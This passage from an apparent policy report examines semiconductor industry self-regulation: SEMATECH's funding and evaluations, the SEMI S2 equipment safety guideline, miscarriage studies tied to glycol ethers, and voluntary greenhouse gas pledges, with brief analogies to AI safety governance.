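SEMATECH had planned to spend more than 80 percent of its budget internally, largely on a factory where it could demonstrate better manufacturing methods. In 1989 an internal study found that members expected to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. SEMATECH concluded that those suppliers might not survive and moved money into contracts with them. Projects with equipment makers grew from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years.

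Some members had joined for the original plan. Harris and LSI Logic told GAO that they had not received the returns they expected and had been more interested in better manufacturing methods than in next-generation equipment. LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in January 1992. Irwin and Klenow say Harris followed in January 1993, while Flamm and Wang date all three departures to 1992. The departing companies complained that SEMATECH had become a source of cash grants for equipment companies.

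Any member could leave after giving two years' notice. This was reasonable for research, where a company that leaves gives up some of the results and saves its dues. A safety consortium with the same rule would have trouble enforcing expensive requirements, because the members that had to change most would be the most likely to leave.

SEMATECH's largest equipment effort was in lithography, the process of transferring circuit patterns onto wafers. By 1991, Japanese companies controlled more than 80 percent of the world market for steppers, the machines that do this. SEMATECH backed GCA, one of the remaining American manufacturers. It bought 14 of GCA's steppers and placed them in four members' factories for testing. Each member could then buy its machines or return them. IBM bought its four, while Advanced Micro Devices leased two and returned two.

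In July 1992, GAO reported that GCA and another American company had closed the technology gap with Japan, and that several SEMATECH members were buying or planning to use GCA's newer models. But GCA later shut down. CSIS says SEMATECH invested $75 million in the company and calls it perhaps the consortium's biggest failure. Critics at the time blamed a fixation on "saving American companies in an increasingly global business." GCA's collapse also shows that funding a supplier can fail without secure demand for its products. A consortium that funded an AI testing laboratory could likewise lose it if members did not hire the laboratory.

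The preference for American companies also governed membership. According to Flamm and Wang, SEMATECH turned away the Japanese chip maker NEC in 1988, even though NEC had a US factory. Irwin and Klenow instead name the US subsidiary of Hitachi, another Japanese company. SEMATECH may have refused both, or one account may be mistaken. Excluding Japanese companies made sense because SEMATECH existed to catch up with them. In a safety consortium, such exclusions would leave a serious gap, because an accident at an excluded company could still hurt the members.

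### What the evaluations found

Members disagreed about whether SEMATECH was worth the money. Of the 13 companies that answered GAO in 1992, six said they were at least breaking even overall, and two more said they had first done so in 1991. Two were disappointed, and three gave no overall answer. Intel spent about $17 million a year on SEMATECH and believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production.

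The economists Link, Teece and Finan tried to estimate the rate of return to SEMATECH's members. They asked members what they had gained from a sample of projects finished by April 1993. Link and Finan (1997) explain in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research* that few such case studies existed because consortium managers and members doubted that one could be rigorous. SEMATECH's members had never tracked the benefits consistently, so some of their answers were guesses. The economists counted a benefit as zero when a company would not put a number on it, which probably made their estimate too low. They did not estimate the benefits to nonmembers or the public, so the study cannot show whether the subsidy was justified.

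Irwin and Klenow looked instead at what companies spent on research. They distinguished two reasons for a consortium. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, it gets members to pay for research that would otherwise be underfunded because of free-riding, so their total research spending should rise. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, it keeps members from duplicating each other's work, so their spending should fall. Irwin and Klenow argued that only commitment justified a subsidy, since companies already have an incentive to share work that saves them money.

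Irwin and Klenow used financial data on 71 companies from 1970 to 1993, including 6 of SEMATECH's 14 members. They compared research spending as a share of sales at members and nonmembers, adjusting for each company's usual level, its age, its spending the year before and industry-wide changes from year to year. Membership appeared to lower the ratio by about 1.4 percentage points. The members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so the reduction came to about $300 million a year. They took this as evidence that members were sharing research.

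Their model also gives a rough idea of how much duplication SEMATECH removed. Suppose 14 members of equal size each pay 1 percent of sales and the government matches it. SEMATECH then spends the equivalent of 28 percent of one member's sales. Suppose also that each dollar SEMATECH spends lets a member cut θ dollars of its own research without falling behind. The member cuts its own research by 28θ percent of sales but pays 1 percent in dues, so its total spending falls by (28θ − 1) percent of sales. If total spending falls by 1.4 percent of sales, θ is about 0.09. Each dollar SEMATECH spent would have replaced about 9 cents of research at each member, or $1.20 across all 14.

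When Flamm and Wang reran the analysis with some of the original data, they could not reproduce many of the published results. The published table had switched the results for research relative to sales with those for research relative to assets. A reported drop of 1.04 percentage points should also have been about 0.01 points. A version that gave more weight to companies with more assets still showed a drop of about 1.5 points. The $300 million figure therefore depends heavily on how one weights the companies.

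The sample had problems too. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making or designing chips, while all six SEMATECH members were among the 11 that made a broad range of chips. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, but their estimates remained imprecise and changed depending on which companies and years they included. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

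They also disputed what a reduction in spending would mean. In the models, commitment can reduce spending when spillovers are low, so a drop does not rule commitment out. Sharing can also raise spending. Two companies might each need the same preliminary research before starting a product of their own, and neither might find it worth paying for both the research and the product. If they split the cost of the research, both products may become profitable, and both companies then spend more than they otherwise would have. So the spending data cannot show whether SEMATECH solved a free-rider problem or only saved its members some duplicate work.

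John Horrigan's 1996 doctoral dissertation, which Flamm and Wang summarize, came closer to measuring who benefited by examining how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. Shares rose strongly for members that both made chips and built systems with them, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but reacted little for members that mainly made chips, such as Intel. Companies outside SEMATECH also seemed to gain somewhat. This suggests that some benefits spilled over, though share prices reflect investors' expectations, not the benefits companies eventually received.

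### Paying without the subsidy

In 1992 GAO asked the 12 remaining members whether they would make up the difference if federal support fell from $100 million a year to $80 million. Ten said or indicated they would not. Yet when the subsidy ended by mutual agreement in fiscal 1996, the members kept SEMATECH going and contributed more than before. Their answers in 1992 may have been partly a bargaining position, since they hoped Congress would renew the grant.

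Flamm and Wang regard companies' willingness to keep paying after the subsidy ended as the only certain evidence that SEMATECH was valuable to a substantial portion of its members. In the ten-firm example, staying out becomes worthwhile at a spillover of three quarters with the subsidy and one half without it. Companies that still chose to pay presumably thought membership gave them substantial benefits that outsiders did not get. Some may also have feared that the consortium would collapse without them. The three companies that valued it least had already left.

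The members' decision does not show that the subsidy was unnecessary. DARPA told GAO that federal money was critical in 1987, when many experts believed that rival chip makers could not cooperate at all. By 1996 the members had years of experience working together. GAO criticized the government for never setting criteria for when its support should end, although Irwin and Klenow mention reports of an implicit understanding that it would last ten years.

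The members also dropped the rule that had kept foreign companies out. SEMATECH began working with some of them in 1995 on equipment for larger wafers, and in 1999 it restructured as International SEMATECH. A few years later its 13 members, five of them foreign, accounted for a much larger share of world chip sales than the founders had in 1987.

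## How chip makers made equipment suppliers meet safety guidelines

SEMATECH had no authority over its members' equipment suppliers, but the members made safety a condition of purchase and used a shared guideline, SEMI S2, to define it. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, lists S2 on its *Semiconductors* guidance page with a note that it is not an OSHA regulation. A supplier could legally ignore S2, but would then have trouble selling to American chip makers.

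### Who wrote S2

SEMI is the trade association of the companies that supply chip makers with equipment and materials. *More Asian participation needed to develop global SEMI standards* (Brown and Bullis, 1998) describes its standards as voluntary technical agreements between suppliers and their customers. Any qualified person in the industry can join a committee for free, and members include chip makers' engineers. Draft standards then go to a worldwide ballot. SEMI requires at least 60 percent of the ballots to be returned, and the committee must consider every objection, but the vote need not be unanimous. In 1998 only about 3 percent of participants came from Asian countries other than Japan.

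Before the SEMI S2 safety guideline, each chip maker had its own safety rules, and so did local officials. Suppliers often learned of these rules only after building a machine, and then had to modify it for each customer. Gartman (1999), in *SEMI S2, Equipment Safety Guideline and Related Safety Standards*, traces the guideline to a group of industry representatives who began planning it in 1985. They wanted to end the wasteful rework, and they feared that outside agencies would impose requirements if the industry did not write its own.

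A 1980 California state study found that the illness rate in microelectronics was three times the average for all industries in the state. *From Clean Rooms to Dirty Water* (Lécuyer, 2017) describes how labor activists who wanted to unionize Silicon Valley's chip plants publicized toxic hazards, filed lawsuits and asked for federal investigations. The companies responded by building up safety engineering groups and sharing their best practices. Injuries and illnesses fell significantly in the first half of the 1980s, although the activists never managed to unionize the industry. Much of the improvement therefore came before S2, under pressure from activists rather than customers.

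SEMATECH and Intel based their own equipment specifications on a draft of S2 in 1989, two years before SEMI published it. Intel's experience with the draft helped shape the final version, but users still found inadequacies within a year. SEMI issued a revision in 1993 and has kept revising S2 since, most recently in 2024. It sells S2 to anyone, for $286 to members and $380 to others. SEMATECH had tried to keep its results from nonmembers, but chip makers had no reason to hide S2, since a supplier that followed it for one customer became cheaper for all of them to deal with.

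### One machine from design to delivery

S2's basic principle is that no single failure should injure anyone, expose anyone to hazardous materials, or damage the equipment or the factory. In the 1993 version, 17 of the 20 sections set out how a machine must perform and left the choice of parts to the designer. The guideline covers electric shock, fire, lasers, toxic gases, earthquakes and other hazards.

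Suppose a supplier is designing a machine that etches wafers with a toxic gas. A fitting might leak, so the engineers enclose the gas line and add a fan that draws air out of the enclosure. Because the fan might also fail, they add a sensor that shuts off the gas when the airflow drops, so that neither a leak nor a fan failure alone harms anyone.

S2 also limits how much gas can reach the surrounding air. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *The U.S. Semiconductor Industry's Environment, Health, and Safety Practices* gives the limits as percentages of the concentration that health experts or regulators consider acceptable at work. The level must stay below 1 percent of that concentration during normal operation. During equipment failures and maintenance, it must not exceed 25 percent in air that a worker might breathe.

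The association, which represents American chip makers, says S2 requires a third party to certify that the machine complies. SEMI has separate guidelines for evaluators' qualifications and for the contents of their reports. Intertek, a company that does these evaluations, tests the machine against all the applicable requirements and writes a report that it calls the key to the buyer's acceptance.

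Intertek markets this service to equipment makers, so an evaluator can depend on business from the company whose machine it is judging. A lenient evaluator might attract more customers. One safeguard is that the report goes to a buyer with its own safety engineers, who will have to deal with the machine for years.

Finally, the buyer compares the report with its purchase terms. If the sensor responds too slowly, the buyer can refuse the machine until the supplier fixes it. The supplier pays for the repair, and the delay can be expensive when a new generation of chips arrives every year or two. By 1999, most American chip makers used S2 as their baseline for accepting equipment, according to Gartman.

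### How SEMATECH helped buyers agree

If a guideline leaves design choices open, chip makers can disagree about what satisfies it. One might accept the airflow sensor, while another might read the same sentence as requiring a second fan. The supplier would then be back to building a different machine for each customer.

SEMATECH's members read S2 differently, so in 1995 they agreed on a common interpretation of the 1993 version, which the consortium issued as an application guide. SEMATECH was well placed to do this because it already brought the main American buyers together and had held workshops on equipment safety in 1988 and 1990. Four years after the guide came out, Gartman wrote that the use of SEMI's safety guidelines still varied from one chip maker to another.

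S2 also gained some legal force that its writers had not planned. Brown and Bullis report that several local governments wrote its provisions into their codes for chip factories. The European Commission agreed that a machine meeting certain sections of S2 would count as meeting the overlapping parts of two European safety directives. Gartman called the results of adoption by regulators mixed, because S2's writers had designed it for managing risk, not as a regulation.

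### The campaign to change SEMATECH's goals

Some campaigners wanted SEMATECH to work on the chemicals themselves. The Campaign for Responsible Technology began in 1991 as a project of the Silicon Valley Toxics Coalition, according to CorpWatch's *The Globalization of High Tech*. In January 1992, the campaign was urging Congress to make the environment an explicit SEMATECH goal with its own budget line. By then, SEMATECH had replaced some arsine, a highly toxic gas, with solid arsenic. The campaign's coordinator, Rand Wilson, called the change important in The Christian Science Monitor's *Getting Silicon Valley Behind a Green Chip*, but wanted the consortium to aim for a nontoxic chip.

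*Addressing ESH issues for the global semiconductor industry* (Remke, Huang and colleagues, 2009) dates SEMATECH's environment, safety and health program to 1993. The timing alone does not show whether the campaign, Congress or the members' own interests led to it. Congress could attach conditions only while SEMATECH wanted federal money, and the board voted in July 1994 to go on without it, according to *SEMATECH 1987-1997*. The program outlived the subsidy by more than a decade. By 2009 much of its work was on saving energy, which cut members' costs too. It was also studying whether workers might inhale tiny particles from polishing fluids.

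### When the harm falls on someone else

A fire in a machine can stop a chip maker's whole production line, so the chip maker has its own reasons to insist on a safe design. A slow injury to a worker's health may cost it much less. Suppose a safety feature costs c and prevents an expected loss of L, and the buyer would bear a share s of that loss. A buyer that considers only its own costs will demand the feature when

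sL > c.

A chip maker would buy a $50,000 safety feature that removes a 1 percent chance of a $20 million fire, because the company would bear the full expected loss of $200,000. If the feature instead prevented $200,000 of expected harm to workers' health, the company might bear only a tenth of that through compensation claims and lost work. It would then not buy the feature, because it would save only $20,000.

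The figures are invented, but the industry faced a real case of this kind. In 1984 a graduate student who worked at Digital Equipment, a computer company, told the epidemiologist Harris Pastides about miscarriages at its chip plant in Massachusetts. Simpson (2017) recounts in *American chipmakers had a toxic problem. Then they outsourced it* that the company paid for a study, which found about twice the expected rate of miscarriages. The Semiconductor Industry Association sent experts to question Pastides, and they concluded that the study had "significant deficiencies." Under public pressure, the association's members then agreed to fund a larger study.

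The first study had weaknesses, since it covered one plant and only 34 pregnancies among production workers. The association's study cost $3.8 million, and the university researchers designed and ran it independently, according to UC Davis' *Miscarriages Tied to Making Computer Chips*. IBM separately hired Johns Hopkins University to study IBM's plants.

*Association of Spontaneous Abortion and Other Reproductive Effects With Work* (Schenker, Gold and colleagues, 1995) reports the results of the association's study and compares them with the other two. The relative risk in the table is the miscarriage rate among women in the fabrication rooms, where workers make the wafers, divided by the rate among other women at the company. A figure of 1.4 means miscarriages were 40 percent more common in the fabrication rooms. The range in brackets shows the uncertainty, and if it includes 1, chance could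 explain the difference.

| Study | Method | Pregnancies | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Equipment | Past pregnancies at one plant | 34 among production workers | About 2 |
| Industry association, past pregnancies | Interviews at 14 companies, with medical records to confirm miscarriages | 891 | 1.43 (0.95–2.09) |
| Industry association, new pregnancies | Daily urine samples from about 400 women | 53 | 1.25 (0.63–1.76) |
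| IBM, past pregnancies | Interviews with 1,963 women from two plants | 1,174 | 1.4 (0.9–1.9) |
| IBM, new pregnancies | Follow-up of 148 women | 92 | 1.3 (0.9–2.0) |

None of the four later results is conclusive alone, but together they are much more persuasive because they come from different women and different methods. Interviews can mislead if women who worry about chemicals remember miscarriages better than other women do. Urine tests avoid that problem and also catch pregnancies that end before a woman notices them, but they detected too few pregnancies for a precise estimate.

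The strongest evidence concerned photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that chip makers use to print circuits. At the time, it contained solvents called ethylene glycol ethers. In the association's study, women with higher exposure to photoresist chemicals had about 2.2 times the miscarriage risk of unexposed women. Of the 33 women with the highest exposure to glycol ethers or two related solvents, 10 miscarried. But the 196 fabrication workers who handled neither photoresist chemicals nor a fluoride etching mixture had no more miscarriages than women who worked elsewhere. IBM's study also found that the risk rose with exposure to glycol ethers. Schenker and colleagues concluded that the solvents probably caused miscarriages, though it was hard to isolate one because women often handled several together.

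Simpson says the studies showed roughly a doubling of the miscarriage rate. The rate did roughly double in the Digital Equipment study and among the most exposed women in the two larger studies, but the increase for all fabrication workers in those two studies was closer to 25 to 40 percent.

Measured air concentrations were well below legal limits, so a plant could comply with the law and still put its workers at risk. One reason may be that glycol ethers pass easily through rubber gloves and skin. A machine could therefore meet a strict limit on airborne chemicals without protecting a woman who handled the liquid.

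### The phase-out and the plants it missed

By December 1992, about six years after Digital Equipment disclosed the first findings, the industry had all three sets of results. The association named glycol ethers as the likely cause and announced that its members would phase them out faster. IBM promised to eliminate them from its chip production worldwide by 1995. In 1993, OSHA proposed exposure limits so low that companies would in practice have had to stop using the chemicals.

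Once chip makers wanted different chemicals, their purchasing power helped persuade suppliers, and photoresist makers said they had changed their formulas. But the Johns Hopkins researchers warned that the safer substitutes cost much more and that the danger might persist overseas. In the mid-1990s, IBM and other American companies signed large contracts to buy memory chips from South Korea. These contracts created a risk that an American company would stop using a chemical at home but buy chips from a plant that still used it.

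Korean scientists tested 10 photoresist samples from Samsung and SK Hynix plants in 2009 and found the most toxic glycol ether in six. When they tested seven chip makers in 2015, samples from those two companies were clean, but one from a smaller company was not. Samsung told Simpson that it could not replicate the 2009 result. It said it could be certain only that it had removed glycol ethers by 2011, though it believed the change had begun earlier. Shin-Etsu, the Japanese company whose product numbers matched the two most contaminated samples, denied ever using the chemical in its photoresists.

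These tests are good evidence that the chemical remained in some plants long after the American phase-out, but they do not show how much of it reached workers. Health studies are less conclusive. *Reproductive Hazards Still Persist in the Microelectronics Industry* (Kim, Kim and Lim, 2015) used Korean insurance claims from 2008 to 2012 to compare women in microelectronics with bank workers, all working women and women outside the workforce, and found a higher risk of miscarriage among the women in microelectronics. The claims did not separate production workers from office staff, and other hazards in the plants could have contributed.

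*The relationship between spontaneous abortion and female workers in the semiconductor industry* (2017) found miscarriage rates of 12.6 percent among Korean women working in wafer fabrication, 14.5 percent in chip packaging and 11.1 percent in clerical work. The overall differences were not statistically significant, but for pregnancies before 2008, the odds of miscarriage among packaging workers were 2.2 times those of clerical workers. The Semiconductor Industry Association cites the study's finding of no significant increase after 2009 but leaves out the result for pregnancies before 2008.

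American buyers could have required Korean chip makers, in their contracts, to stop using glycol ethers, just as they required equipment suppliers to meet S2. Samsung, citing confidentiality, would not tell Simpson whether any customer had asked for health protections, and IBM declined to comment. A memory chip works equally well whether or not making it harmed someone, so buyers had little commercial reason to ask for such protections.

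Checking would also have been difficult. A university team that SK Hynix hired found that two of its plants used about 430 chemical products each. The team identified 157 ingredients, but suppliers withheld another 363 as trade secrets, even from the plants' own safety managers.

### The industry's record and its critics

The Semiconductor Industry Association argues that chip making is now among the safest kinds of manufacturing. In 2022 American chip makers reported 1.1 injuries or illnesses per 100 workers, compared with 3.2 in all manufacturing. The association also cites a Vanderbilt University study it commissioned, which found no increase in cancer deaths among more than 100,000 workers. Another Vanderbilt study found that over 98 percent of 60,000 air measurements were below the strictest exposure limits of the time.

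The injury figures are impressive, but they do not isolate the effect of S2, because automation has also moved workers away from chemicals. They are also a poor measure of illnesses that appear years later or that nobody connects with work. The air measurements are less reassuring because the miscarriage studies found harm at plants where chemical levels were already well below the legal limits.

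Critics still do not trust the industry to protect workers voluntarily. The Sierra Club (2023) joined more than 50 labor, environmental and other groups that accused the industry of a long history of harming workers and their children. Their letter concerned companies receiving grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. A letter released by the Office of Senator Markey asked the Commerce Department to put "clear and enforceable conditions" on those grants, including protections for workers. Such conditions could cover harms that a customer has no reason to care about, but they would apply only to plants that take the money.

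### When buyers will enforce a safety rule

Buyers enforced S2 because a dangerous machine threatened their own factories and an evaluator could inspect the machine before they accepted it. A few large customers also bought much of the equipment, so a supplier could not easily ignore them when they all asked for the same thing. The workers who handled glycol ethers had none of these advantages, since they did not write the purchase contracts and the harm did not appear in the product.

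Buyers of AI would probably be just as selective. A hospital might refuse to pay for a diagnostic system until an outside laboratory had measured its error rate, because wrong diagnoses would hurt its patients and expose it to lawsuits. It would have much less reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. Foreign customers of the US export program could write the first kind of test into their contracts, even though the Commerce Department does not require it. A government would probably have to require or pay for the second kind, because most of the people at risk are not customers.

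## How the chip industry cut greenhouse gases under a pledge nobody could enforce

Chip buyers had little reason to care how much greenhouse gas a factory released, since the gas did not damage the chips or the buyers' own plants. Chip makers' trade associations still pledged in 1999 to bring these emissions 10 percent below 1995 levels by 2010, although nobody could punish them for missing the target. They later reported a cut of 32 percent. They then set another voluntary target for 2020 and missed it.

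The gases are perfluorocompounds, or PFCs, which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for a very long time. Chip makers use them to etch circuits into wafers and to clean the chambers where machines deposit thin films. Between 10 and 80 percent of the gas passes through the machines unchanged and escapes, according to *Semiconductor Industry*, a page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The industry took up PFCs around the time it lost another useful group of chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons, which governments were phasing out because they damage the ozone layer.

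### The 1999 pledge

The World Semiconductor Council is a forum for chip makers' associations from the main producing regions. It grew out of a 1996 agreement between the American and Japanese associations. Governments meet to discuss the recommendations it sends them, which gives it official recognition, but they do not supervise its members.

The council adopted the PFC goal in Fiuggi, Italy, in April 1999. EPA's *International Activities* explains that Korean and Taiwanese companies had used very little PFC in 1995, so Korea measured its cut from 1997 and Taiwan from the average of 1997 and 1999. Because their use was growing, the later baselines also gave them more room to emit. The goal applied to each association as a whole, and individual companies had no targets.

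### How the US agreement worked

American chip makers had signed a first agreement with EPA in 1996. They promised to try to reduce emissions, report them and study whether a target made sense. A second agreement in 2000, EPA's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Semiconductor Industry Association, applied the 10 percent goal to the combined emissions of the participating companies' US plants.

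Each year, every company estimated its emissions using one of the methods that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, had published for chip making. Each company sent its estimate, with a written explanation of the method, to a third party that EPA and the association had accepted. The third party added up the estimates and gave EPA only the totals for all PFCs and for each gas.

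EPA could also visit the third party's offices and read the individual estimates and explanations, but only after the third party had removed the companies' names. Officials could match each estimate with its explanation, so they could notice that a company had used the wrong method, but they could not tell which one. The agreement did not provide for inspectors to measure emissions at the factories.

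Suppose three companies each emitted 100 tons in 1995 and have a collective target of 270 tons. If one cuts to 50, another cuts to 90 and the third rises to 130, they meet the target exactly. The public sees only the combined total, so it can't tell that one company increased its emissions by 30 percent.

In 2007, when California was considering its own rules, the Semiconductor Industry Association gave the state company-by-company figures for the participants there. *Perfluorocarbon Emissions by the Semiconductor Industry* (2007) shows that between 1995 and 2006, Intel's emissions in California fell by 80 percent and those of AMD and its spin-off Spansion fell by more than 95 percent. NEC's had more than doubled by 2003 and were still about a fifth above their 1995 level in 2006.

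The agreement asked companies to adopt only techniques that were technically feasible, cost-effective and commercially available. A company could leave by giving written notice, and EPA or the association could end the agreement "at any time, for any reason, with no penalty." The text stated that the agreement was "not enforceable by any party."

EPA offered companies public recognition and help with technical conferences and regulatory obstacles. The agreement also said companies with good data could expect a favorable position in any future program that rewarded early action. EPA kept its legal power to regulate PFCs if the voluntary effort failed.

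Anonymous pooling let companies report emissions without the risk of revealing details of their production to competitors. They might have refused to report under their own names. A total is also a reasonable measure of progress on climate, because a ton of gas does the same damage whichever factory releases it. But if one AI developer's model helps someone cause a disaster, its competitors' good records do not cancel the harm, so a pooled safety score could hide the most dangerous company.

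### What the companies achieved

US participants' emissions peaked at about 1.4 million metric tons of carbon equivalent in 1999, then fell below 0.8 million in 2006, which met the 2010 goal of about 0.9 million four years early. (One ton of carbon equivalent is 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent.) Final emissions were 31 percent below 1995 levels in the United States and 32 percent below the baselines worldwide, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Industry Exceeds Goal to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2011).

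These cuts came while chip production was growing quickly. The association's 2007 paper included a projection that global emissions would have risen more than sevenfold between 1995 and 2010 without controls. *Estimating the Impact of Migration to Asian Foundry Production* (Bartos, Lieberman and Burton), a study by an EPA official and two consultants, projected a fivefold rise. The pledge can't be credited with the whole difference between projected and actual emissions, because the projections assume that factories took no steps to reduce emissions, and some would probably have adopted more efficient processes anyway.

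### Why emissions fell

The best explanation for the cuts is that much of the work was fairly easy. The association attributed most of the reduction to factories replacing hexafluoroethane, which they used to clean deposition chambers, with nitrogen trifluoride. The new gas breaks down more completely during cleaning, so less of it escapes. Cleaning happens between production runs, so changing the gas is less likely to spoil the chips. Fine-tuning the process could also cut cleaning emissions by 10 to 50 percent in some cases.

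Etching was much harder to change because the gas shapes the circuit itself. A factory that switches etching gases must run slow, expensive tests to show that its chips are as good as before. Semiconductor Digest's *Etch abatement needed to meet WSC goals* reports that the effort to meet the 2010 target focused mainly on deposition chambers, which left etching as the main area for improvement.

The pledge's effect is difficult to separate from that of new technology. US emissions peaked in 1999, the year of the pledge, but the 180-nanometer generation of chips also entered production around then. According to *Modelling China's Semiconductor Industry Fluorinated Compound Emissions* (Bartos, Kshetry and Burton, 2007), cutting emissions became much more cost-effective with that generation, when equipment makers built the new cleaning methods into their machines.

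The pledge may have helped create that technology. When the US effort began, companies had little or no access to equipment that destroyed PFCs in factory exhaust. The council promised to work with equipment and gas suppliers, and the industry put the 2010 goal into its technology roadmap, a shared forecast that suppliers used to plan products. Suppliers could then expect many customers to want cleaner machines at about the same time. Chip makers had similarly used their joint buying power to get safer equipment.

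The small number of participants probably helped too. The council's members had more than 90 percent of world chip-making capacity in the late 1990s, which limited free-riding by outsiders. But concentration cannot explain why they wanted to cut emissions. Chip making accounted for only about 0.12 percent of US greenhouse gas emissions, so even eliminating them would have done little to protect the companies from climate change. They needed some other benefit, such as a better reputation or freedom from regulation.

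The companies used the pledge to argue against regulation. The association's 2007 paper urged California not to regulate, arguing that the voluntary program was already working. It pointed to the European Union, whose 2006 law on fluorinated gases set no specific emission limits for chip makers after an expert group had praised the industry's voluntary action. This shows that companies saw the pledge as a possible substitute for regulation, though not that they would have emitted more without the threat of regulation. California's Air Resources Board still adopted emission limits for chip plants in 2009.

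Customer pressure has the least support. The association's account credits process changes, new gases and exhaust treatment, and does not mention demands from buyers.

### Factories outside the pledge

A cut in emissions at factories covered by a standard can overstate the total reduction if production moves to factories that aren't covered. Economists call this leakage. Bartos, Lieberman and Burton examined it around 2004, when more companies were hiring contract manufacturers, known as foundries, to make their chips.

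They expected the share of world capacity outside the council to rise from under 10 percent in the late 1990s to almost 20 percent by 2005. About 60 percent of that outside capacity would be in China, Malaysia and Singapore. To estimate emissions in 2010, they forecast world demand for silicon, divided production among regions largely according to expected investment, and multiplied production by the emissions each type of chip would cause without controls.

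Their results, in millions of tons of carbon equivalent, suggested that the members could not control the industry's emissions alone:

| | 1995 | 2010, expected investment | 2010, rapid growth in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council members, without controls | 6.3 | 28.0 | 24.9 |
| Everyone else, without controls | 0.8 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Council members, if they met the goal | – | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Even in the milder case, factories outside the pledge would emit more than the members' combined limit, which was 10 percent below their 1995 emissions. World emissions would therefore have exceeded that limit even if the members had shut every plant.

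The goal also became easier to meet for countries that lost production. If the United States had kept its 2000 share of world capacity, it would have needed to cut its 2010 emissions by 87 percent from what they would have been without controls. With rapid growth in China, a 77 percent cut would be enough. Bartos and colleagues pointed out that some of the American reduction would then come from production moving elsewhere.

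They assumed that outsiders would do nothing, which probably made the problem look worse than it was. Equipment makers sell worldwide, so a new factory in China could buy machines with the cleaner process already built in. But the problem was real, because some capacity remained outside the council even with China as a member. By 2007 the Semiconductor Industry Association put the council's share of world capacity at about 85 percent.

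China's association had joined in June 2006 without accepting an emissions target. A 1995 baseline made little sense for China, which had barely begun making advanced chips that year. The 2007 study by Bartos and colleagues estimated that, without controls, China's emissions would reach 6.8 million to 15 million tons by 2020, compared with 4.3 million for the five original members if they kept to their goal. It suggested that China aim for 10 percent below its 2005 level by 2020. China instead joined the other members in a common goal announced in 2011. The members also began counting factories that their companies ran outside the council's regions.

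In 2006, four California chip makers outside the US agreement emitted nearly twice as much PFC as the three participants there. The comparison does not adjust for how much each group produced, but it shows how much a report of success can leave out when it covers only participants. Among the participants in California, three companies that stopped making chips there accounted for more than a quarter of the reduction since 1995, and by 2006 two of the three remaining sites did mainly research and development, which uses little PFC.

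### The easier measure and the missed target

The 1999 pledge limited total emissions. For its 2020 goal, the council instead used emissions per square centimeter of wafer, and expected better practices at new factories to bring this rate 30 percent below its 2010 level. The industry could meet this goal even if its total emissions rose. For example, if the rate fell by 30 percent while wafer production rose by 50 percent, total emissions would rise by 5 percent.

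By 2017 the rate had fallen 21.6 percent, but total emissions were 3.9 percent higher than in 2010, according to the World Semiconductor Council (2018). Those figures imply that wafer production had grown by about a third. The council said further cuts were getting harder, partly because more complex chips sometimes needed additional gases.

Progress then almost stopped, which fits the view that the 2010 success depended heavily on inexpensive changes to chamber cleaning. The final reduction was 22.9 percent. European Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Industry Meets to Discuss Challenges and Ambitions Beyond the Pandemic* (2021) presented this as the completion of the program, without mentioning the 30 percent goal. No company faced a penalty. Results also varied by region. Electronic Specifier's *European fluorinated greenhouse gas emissions cut by 42%* reports that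 European chip makers cut their total emissions by 42 percent over the decade. They announced this while the EU was reviewing its law on these gases.

Changes in measurement may also have affected the result. In 2014 the council learned that one region had submitted wrong data, which had made a 7.1 percent reduction in the emissions rate look like a slight increase. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *GAMS Outcomes* (2014) says the region found the error itself. The association also expected reported US emissions to rise because American companies were switching to the EPA's method for mandatory reporting.

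Unlike the earlier anonymous totals, the mandatory reports track the emissions of individual chip factories. EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which requires them, began collecting data in 2010. *Semiconductor Industry to Continue Action on Climate Change* (Isaacs 2017), written for the chip makers' association, noted that US regulation had "codified" what companies once reported voluntarily. The government did not turn the emissions target itself into law.

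Plant-level data can also show the cause of a large drop in total emissions. Emissions from US electronics manufacturing fell 25.7 percent between 2011 and 2013, but *Emission Trends in Electronics Manufacturing* attributes this mainly to one plant that burned less fuel. From 2011 to 2020, reported emissions fell 15.7 percent.

This reporting may not last. In September 2025, EPA proposed to permanently end the reporting requirement for 46 categories of sources, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). The program covers 47, including electronics manufacturing. While it worked on the proposal, the agency moved the deadline for 2025 data from March 31 to October 30, 2026. It told Manufacturing Dive that the program had "no material impact on improving human health and the environment." Repeal would make Americans rely more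 on what the industry chooses to publish.

The industry's promises to report its progress have weakened. In 2018 the council said it would report every year. The World Semiconductor Council (2025) changed this to "periodically," and the World Semiconductor Council (2026) says only that it "aims to share" progress. All of these promises concerned pooled figures.

The current goal is a "reduction rate" of 85 percent by 2030, up from 82.6 percent in 2022. The rate seems to mean the share of potential emissions that companies prevent. If so, the share that escapes would fall from 17.4 to 15 percent, or by about a seventh. But if potential emissions grew by more than 16 percent over those eight years, actual emissions would still rise. Global chip sales rose 26 percent in 2025 alone, though sales are only a rough guide to the use of these gases. A newer industry group, the Semiconductor Climate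 Consortium, hopes to cut members' direct emissions 43 percent below 2019 levels by 2030, but SEMI describes the consortium's ambitions as non-binding.

### Responsible Care, a pledge that did not cut pollution

The chemical industry's experience was less encouraging. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade group, launched a program called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Member companies had to join the program and promise to follow codes of good management on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. But they assessed their own progress, and in the early years they needed no outside audit and had little reason to fear expulsion.

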